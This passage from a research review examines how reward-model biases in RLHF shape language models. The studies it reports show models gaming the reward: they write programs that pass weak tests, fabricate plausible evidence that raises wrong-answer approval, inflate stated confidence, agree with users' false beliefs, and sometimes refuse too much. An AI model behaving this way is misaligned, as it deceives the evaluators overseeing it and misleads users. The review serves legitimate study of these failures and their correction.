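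Evaluators then judged answers from before and after PPO without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the 10 programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The last column counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
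|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS. These figures are often quoted as percentage increases, but the relative increases are around 60%. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

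Lack of effort doesn't explain this. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after PPO and wrote slightly more tests. The researchers also paid more for correct verdicts.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers misled them. Before PPO, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, sometimes defending one option and ending with the other. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. One would expect this from a reward that rises with coherence whether or not the evidence is real.

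In programming, the model learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests, and confident prose played no part. In one example, the program written after PPO passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before PPO. Yet the later program passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier one failed the first test. Programs written after PPO were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

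As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with a reward for true correctness and had people evaluate answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy went up, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. PPO itself was therefore not the main cause of the larger rise under those rewards.

### Missing stories

The rewards in the reading task were worse than the published description suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The models could therefore score how good an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the text.

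The code also cut the policy's prompt to about 480 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. Policies trained this way learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, either A or B depending on the policy. The reward could measure only the quality of the argument, which a model can improve even when it can't find the answer.

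Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, had the policy reason before answering, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, which is chance with two options.

Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model with the stories cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the stories. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper did not mention the restriction.

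This criticism greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF misleads people, at least for the reading task. No competent developer would knowingly train a model on questions about stories that neither the model nor the reward model could read. But the original result is still informative about rewards that can't detect correctness. Training then improves whatever the reward can detect, and the evaluators' verdicts show that this fooled people as well as the reward model. Developers face a similar problem whenever a rater lacks the time or knowledge to check an answer.

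Nobody has repeated the human evaluation with the corrected setup, so it is unknown whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if they did, people might be misled less often overall. Suppose evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before the corrected training and 70.2% after it, the same rate as after the original training with this reward. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, wrong answers that win approval would fall from 24% of all answers to 20%.

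The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most problems were complete, and the reward was based on running the programs. Its weakness, a realistic one, was that it relied on just two easy tests. The result is only weak evidence about learned reward models, because the experiment didn't use one.

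### Overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation occurs when the score that training maximises keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

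More optimisation does not always reduce accuracy. In recent reruns by Chandna and colleagues, the reward rose every time, but accuracy fell slightly in their copy of the original setup, stayed near chance with Llama 3.1 and shortened stories, and rose by 23 points with full stories. They argue that a policy has little incentive to exploit a reward's flaws when correct answers score so highly.

That argument is convincing for questions with findable answers, but less so where correctness adds little to the score, as on hard questions that raters can barely judge. Also, if a training run stops while accuracy is still rising, we can't tell from it what further training would have done.

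### Formatting

Layout is an easy way for a policy to earn reward, since adding bold type requires no knowledge of the subject. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, who had used a small number of one-sided pairs to make a reward model favour bold type and lists, then optimised language models against biased rewards of this kind. Best-of-N selection favoured formatted answers, and so did iterative preference training, in which the policy writes new answers, the reward model labels the better and worse ones, and the policy trains on those labels before the next round. The researchers' explanation is that a model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content.

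The bias compounds if each round of training uses the previous policy as its reference. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.64 in favour of lists, three rounds would raise the share of answers with a list from 20% to 63%.

Since the researchers introduced the bias deliberately, the cause is clearer here than in most studies of finished chatbots. The experiments can't show how much of the formatting in commercial models comes from the same kind of bias, because developers also use well-formatted answers in supervised fine-tuning.

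### Confidence before and after training

Zhou and colleagues compared language models at different stages of training by asking them exam questions and prompting them to express their certainty. Three versions of GPT-3 represented the base, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF stages. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way.

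The reversal fits the labels in the same study, where raters preferred strengthened texts to hedged ones, although they preferred plain texts to both. A model that has to express some level of certainty can't produce the plain version. But the comparison is weak evidence about the reward, because Llama 2's chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and OpenAI published too little about its three models to rule out other differences. All of these models also date from 2023 or earlier.

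Leng and colleagues compared the confidence that two public models stated before and after preference training. One model had gone through PPO and the other through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the earlier versions gave a range of confidence ratings from 0 to 10, while the later versions gave mostly high ones.

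Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves and measured the expected calibration error. This metric groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. They report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B the published figures show the error falling in 9 of 12 comparisons (six datasets, each with two ways of prompting).

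The error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. If a model is overconfident in every group, then

calibration error = average confidence − accuracy

so adding the accuracy to the error recovers the average confidence. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while confidence rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%, because it had almost no room to rise. Calibration improved even though the model sounded slightly surer of itself.

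A third version of Llama3-8B comes closest to showing the reward's effect. Leng and colleagues kept the same starting model and reward model, but changed a quarter of the single-turn training prompts to ask for a confidence rating. The reward model, which favours high ratings, could now score these ratings. The table gives the model's average confidence when it answered directly, recovered from the published figures.

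| Dataset | Before PPO | After PPO with ordinary prompts | After PPO with some requests for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 92.6% | 93.7% | 99.7% |
| SciQ (science) | 96.6% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 87.3% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Professional Knowledge | 91.1% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

Ordinary PPO barely changed the language model's stated confidence. When the reward model had confidence ratings to score, stated confidence rose almost to the maximum, even on TruthfulQA, where the language model was right only 44% of the time. On SciQ, the ratings also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones, as their AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.50, which is chance.

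A reward model's bias therefore had little effect on a behaviour that training seldom produced, but a large effect once training produced it regularly. The effect also depends on the model. Mistral-7B, trained with a different reward model, went only from 90% to 92% on TruthfulQA under the same change of prompts. In one 2026 training run, RLHF with an uncorrected reward left confidence unchanged. RLHF therefore makes models overconfident in some runs but not in others.

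### Variety among answers

Preference training should make a model's answers more alike if raters prefer familiar text and optimisation concentrates probability on high-scoring answers. It often does, but recent work has also found large losses of diversity at other stages of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced these losses through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the model from every stage of training.

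The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They compared three training routes that start from the same base model. The Think route teaches the model to reason at length before answering, the Instruct route teaches it to answer directly, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

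| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training substantially reduced the diversity of answers on the Instruct route. The same method reduced it very little on the Think route, because supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss during fine-tuning to the data, since the Think examples came from only two other language models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a good part of the lost diversity when it trained on examples from more sources.

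None of these stages directly tests human raters' preferences. The reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could check, and the DPO pairs came largely from differences between language models and from judgements by GPT models. A checkable reward may also reduce variety less, because it scores all correct answers equally and so doesn't favour any one of them. Still, on school mathematics, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during reinforcement learning, as it settled on one way of solving the problems.

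Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from many of them being wrong in different ways, and losing that variety doesn't hurt users. To exclude it, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained, so most of it was a real narrowing. On one set of programming tasks, only 38% remained.

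The trade-off is clearest in fiction. After the full Think or Instruct training, the models' stories were about 63% less diverse, yet a language model judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. Their vocabulary had become more varied, so the models were telling similar stories in different words. Someone who reads only one story gets a better one and can't tell how similar the others are.

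Post-trained models can also be more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues compared how similar four instruction-tuned models' programs were with how similar human solutions to the same problems were. The ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did and others wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratio closer to 1, whether it started above or below. On opinion surveys, three of the four models initially gave much less varied answers than human respondents, and fine-tuning largely corrected this too.

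Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore variety if the examples are varied, but this doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of lost variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF with PPO reduced the diversity of summaries but had no meaningful effect on the diversity of answers to general instructions.

Repeated names in fiction show how easily people blame the wrong training stage for a model's behaviour. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) collected stories from 20 language models and found that two randomly chosen characters from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. Names would repeat that often if each model picked from about 14 equally common ones. Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

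Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one habit of language models, writing stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. That model could have learned the habit by imitation, without any reward for it, even though a preference for familiar text seems an obvious explanation.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI could trace a verbal habit to a reward because it had its own training records. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. The company was not especially alarmed until the habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

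The first clue was that "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with that personality as elsewhere.

This alone did not show that the reward was a cause, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language and could have produced some mentions of goblins without any training. OpenAI's audit provided stronger evidence. It found that the Nerdy reward favoured the creature words in 76.2% of datasets, though that percentage does not measure how strongly it favoured them.

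The habit also spread to answers that this reward never scored. OpenAI tracked the words during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The reweighting formula does not predict this because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts would leave all other answers unchanged. A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that makes mentions of goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in others.

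A later model could also learn the habit by imitation, even if its own rewards were neutral, because developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress these mentions.

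OpenAI reports no training run that removed only the Nerdy reward, so the share of the increase that the reward caused is unknown. Still, the scores, the concentration in one personality and the growth during training all support OpenAI's explanation. The increase was probably easier to notice because "goblin" is a rare word. A reward that slightly favoured unhedged answers could make them spread in the same way, but users would be much less likely to notice a missing "I'm not sure".

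## What happens when the reward is corrected

Researchers who try to correct reward models remove one preference from the reward, leave the rest alone and check what changes. This is close to the comparison missing from OpenAI's account of the goblins. If a model trained on the corrected reward sounds less confident, the removed preference was part of the cause of the original model's confident tone.

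Such comparisons can mislead because a correction may remove something useful along with the bias, and because many studies only rescore existing answers without using the new reward to train a model or select answers.

### Correcting the preference for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues, who had found that reward models favour high confidence numbers whatever the quality of the response, tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model. They took preference pairs, added a random high or low confidence rating to each response, and fine-tuned the reward model to minimise

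−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the model to score the better response higher when it comes with high confidence, and the second trains it to score the worse response higher when it comes with low confidence. This needs no answer key because the preference label is used as a proxy for correctness.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. The training code removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and compares that score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With s as the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

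r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Stated confidence works like the stake in a bet. If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 5 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence. An answer that scores −1 gets −3 at full confidence and also 1 at zero confidence.

The corrected runs should be compared with the Llama3-8B model whose stated confidence rose almost to the maximum once its training prompts asked for ratings, because they used the same starting model and also asked for ratings. The table gives average stated confidence for direct answers, again recovered from the published figures. The values are upper limits because some groups of answers may have been underconfident.

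| Dataset | Accuracy | Original reward | Retrained reward model | Adjusted calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 77% | 99.7% | 89.1% | 81.6% |
| SciQ | 90–91% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 44–47% | 98.8% | 86.9% | 79.4% |
| Professional Knowledge | 48–50% | 99.6% | 88.7% | 81.2% |

Confidence fell on every dataset while accuracy barely changed, which is good evidence that the reward model's preference caused the earlier rise in confidence. Scores on two general chat benchmarks stayed close to those from ordinary PPO, so the correction did little harm to general chat performance.

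The corrected models were still badly overconfident. On school mathematics without written reasoning, they were right only 10–12% of the time but claimed roughly 90% confidence or more. Lower confidence was not always more informative, either. On TruthfulQA, the adjusted calculation produced the lowest confidence, but its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.49).

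The formula for the second correction suggests one reason. The reward is linear in the confidence rating s, so the rating that earns the most is 100% if the answer's expected score is above the running average and 0% if it is below. A model therefore gains nothing by reporting 60% confidence when that is accurate. The running average also combines scores from different prompts, although a reward model's scores have no common zero point across prompts. If every answer to a prompt scores above the average, the formula rewards high confidence even in the worst one.

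### Scoring confidence against correctness

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate. It is a formula for scoring stated probabilities under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is the best-known example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added it to the usual reward for correct answers. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

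R = c − (q − c)²

A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The table works this out for two answers.

| Stated confidence | Answer is 70% likely to be right | Answer is 30% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 70% | **0.49** | −0.07 |
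| 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.33 | **0.09** |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In both columns, the average reward is highest when the model rates its confidence honestly. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a reward for correctness alone, the average would be 0.70 throughout the first column and 0.30 throughout the second, whatever confidence the model stated.

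Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be uncertain. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The new reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics, the calibration error was 0.26 with correctness alone and 0.10 with the new reward.

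After training with the correctness-only reward, the model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed full confidence every time. Calibration error on HotpotQA still fell from the base model's 0.53, because accuracy rose by 23 points. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 with the correctness-only reward and fell to 0.21 with the combined reward.

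A second language model, trained separately to predict whether the first one's answers were right, provided most of this benefit without changing the original reward. It reached 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, slightly worse than changing the reward, and required running two large models.

With the Brier score alone, an answer that is 70% likely to be right and is given with 70% confidence scores −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, the maximum. Adding a reward for correctness removes the incentive to answer wrongly only if that reward is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. If the penalty counts double, an answer with an honestly stated probability p of being right scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the deliberately wrong answer scores higher.

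*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested whether models really learn to give up. It reports the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar version of HotpotQA, by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
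| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, and the model earns a higher expected reward by giving up when its chance of being right is below about 65%. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might welcome that on a question the model would probably get wrong, though the study counts it as an error. But the model also lost accuracy on easy questions, which shows that it had stopped giving answers it could have got right.

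Models do not always act on this incentive. The double penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced it to almost zero on another. All these rewards also need an answer key, so they offer little help with advice or essays, where a developer has to rely on preference labels, as Leng and colleagues did.

### Adding pairs in which the biased answer loses

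A developer can also correct a reward model through its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models favoured jargon and vagueness far more than people did. The researchers then took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The new pairs kept their original labels, so the response with the feature always lost. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

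Disagreement with people's majority choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The average hides opposite results:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The method helped most where the reward models had favoured a feature much more than people did. It made the models worse on structure, which people also liked, and on sycophancy, which the models had favoured less often than people did. The new pairs trained the models to always prefer the response without the feature, but most people preferred lists.

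The response that GPT-4o rewrote had also already lost its original comparison. A reward model can therefore get many of the new labels right without changing how it scores jargon, so the pairs teach it less about jargon than they appear to. Pairing a response with its own rewritten version would isolate jargon better, provided that people supplied the labels.

The researchers showed that a few targeted examples can change which answers a reward model scores higher. They did not train a language model on the corrected rewards, so their results don't show how such a model would behave.

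### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the vector h. The researchers collected these vectors for hedged answers and for plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from every new vector:

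h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h that lies along p. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, this is the same as setting the reward model's weight on that direction to zero. The method works well if the direction mostly represents hedging, but it also removes any useful information that lies along it.

The correction reduced the bias against hedging with "I'm not entirely sure" in all five reward models. Afterward, every model scored plain answers higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions it had ranked wrongly. Before the correction, most scored plain answers higher almost regardless of whether they had ranked the question correctly. So the reward models apparently did contain some information about their own reliability, which a blanket preference for directness had masked.

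The right amount of correction differed between reward models. Fein and colleagues applied the same method to the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high", and measured how closely the preferred label tracked correctness.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
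| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Removing the direction entirely doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B and cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had started with the best calibration. In those two models, the direction evidently carried information about correctness as well as bias.

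Length also had a direction that could be removed. On RewardBench 2, removing it reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in the old DeBERTa model. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised wordy solutions, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction.

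Fein and colleagues also used the length-corrected reward models to choose among 64 answers to each prompt. Average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On everyday requests, the corrected models' choices had length-adjusted win rates of 51.5–54.4% for four of the five reward models, but the original choices did better for AllenAI-Llama-8B. These gains are small, but they matter more than a better correlation because they concern answers a user would receive. No one has tested the hedging correction this way.

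Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. This fits their finding that a linear classifier could barely tell the two kinds of agreement apart in the reward models' activations. Agreement is sycophantic when the user is wrong, but a direction that represents agreement with the user does not encode whether the user is right.

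### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

Shapira and colleagues penalise agreement only on prompts where the user is known to be wrong. The corrected reward is r − λ · A, where r is the original reward, λ is the size of the penalty, and A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't.

To find the right λ, recall that training weights each answer by exp(r/β). Let m₁ be the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ that of the others. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β), and agreement keeps its original share if the result equals m₀. This gives

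λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁ / m₀))

If every agreeing answer outscores every correction by 0.85, λ is 0.85 and the penalty cancels the gap. If corrections already score high enough above agreeing answers, λ is zero and training can reduce agreement as usual. Shapira and colleagues prove that training on the corrected reward produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among all those that agree no more often than the original model.

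The penalty depends on β as well as on the scores. In the earlier case, every correction scores 1, while 1% of agreeing answers score 5 and the rest score 0. At β = 1 no penalty is needed. At β = 0.5 the penalty has to be 1.70, even though agreeing answers score lower on average. That penalty holds agreement at 30%, but over 99% of the agreeing answers are now ones that score 5. The penalty controls how often the model agrees but not which agreeing answers it gives, and it doesn't reduce sycophancy that was there before training.

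Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They have not trained a model with either penalty. They point to earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

The correction depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer endorses a belief by selective emphasis rather than by saying "yes". Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a false belief and each scores 5β higher than a correction. Without a penalty, strong optimisation raises agreement to 98%. A penalty of 5β with a perfect detector keeps it at 30%. But if the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, those answers keep their 5β advantage and agreement still rises to 87%,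 nearly all of it in answers the detector misses.

### A length penalty with side effects

Many developers have corrected rewards for length, since raters and older reward models tended to favour long answers. For example, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) fits a small model to the curve that relates length to reward, which need not be a straight line, and uses it to separate length from reward. The paper reports less wordy answers and better length-adjusted win rates after DPO and best-of-N selection.

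Lamparth and colleagues asked what else changes when length is penalised. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and β = 0.02. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

The twelve training runs covered three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. At λ = 8, the penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens. The trained models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and questions from TriviaQA, for which they had to produce their own answers and state their confidence.

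| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

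The models trained with λ = 0 went through the same training with the same reward model, and their confidence and accuracy did not change. So the penalty, rather than RLHF in general, caused the changes in the other models. Similarly, Leng and colleagues found that ordinary PPO barely changed confidence on prompts that didn't ask for it.

At λ = 8, the answers were shorter, as intended, and MMLU scores showed no problem. But the model answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, while stating slightly higher confidence. The size of this drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction but close to what chance could produce.

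Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to the policy shifting to confidence, another feature the reward model scores highly, once it could no longer gain reward from length. Cutting hedges shortens an answer and also raises its score under a reward model that penalises hedging.

This explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only part of the result. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Sounding surer would not by itself make a model worse at answering trivia questions. The penalty also cannot simply have outweighed the rest of the reward, because training without a penalty left accuracy at its starting level, and a weaker signal should have done the same. The penalised training made free-form answers worse for a reason nobody has yet identified.

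It would also help to know whether the reward model favoured stated confidence in the answers the trained policy wrote, and whether the policy refused more often. Lamparth and colleagues checked neither. More refusals are a real possibility, because Miao and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, found signs that models trained with a similar length penalty became overcautious and refused too much, which is almost the opposite of overconfidence.

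Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, although a penalty on length could have increased it, because disagreeing takes explanation. Lamparth and colleagues found that when eight language models answered people whom a Reddit community had blamed, responses endorsing the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and limited training answers to 256 tokens. It shows that a length penalty can have serious side effects, but not that it usually does.

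### Why tests on fixed answers miss the side effects

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. They confirm that the score no longer follows length and that the reward model still picks the better answer as often as before. A correction can pass both checks and still harm the trained language model, because training leads it to write answers that the fixed set doesn't contain.

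Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, and the reward is the sum of all three. The correction deletes the length term. The three properties are unrelated in the fixed test answers, so the test always gives the same reassuring result. But in the answers a particular language model writes, length may correlate with the other two. The length term then also rewards properties that are common in longer answers, so deleting it shifts the model toward the properties of shorter ones. In this construction, the deletion changes each property by −1/β times its correlation with length. The table uses β = 1 and adapts their numbers to a model whose longer answers are more hedged.

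| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward model, the correction and the test results are the same in all four rows. Only the language model differs, and the outcome ranges from a clean success to a loss of quality. No test on those fixed answers could distinguish the rows, even if we knew each answer's true quality perfectly.

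If the test answers come from the language model that is about to be trained, a developer can estimate the result of training in advance by reweighting them by exp(r/β). This works for mild optimisation but can become unreliable under strong optimisation, because the estimate then depends on the few highest-scoring answers, and a sample may contain none of them.

The problem also occurs with real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues retested a correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how scores vary with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt, where selection takes place. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from mildly favouring longer answers (0.09) to clearly favouring shorter ones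 (−0.23). When the five corrected reward models chose among sampled answers, the quality of the chosen answers to everyday requests fell for two of them, and accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one.

Fein and colleagues' linear method did better in the same comparison. The two studies share several authors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Twelve were reported to improve answers after optimisation, but their evaluations did not track other features that might have shifted. The researchers recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with the corrected reward on at least two different language models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness each time.

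That would have caught the TriviaQA losses. It would still miss any feature that nobody thought to measure, and reward models can reward strange ones. A separate audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite tested Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from their experiment, on rewritten answers of equal length. The model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with an invented quotation from a named official.
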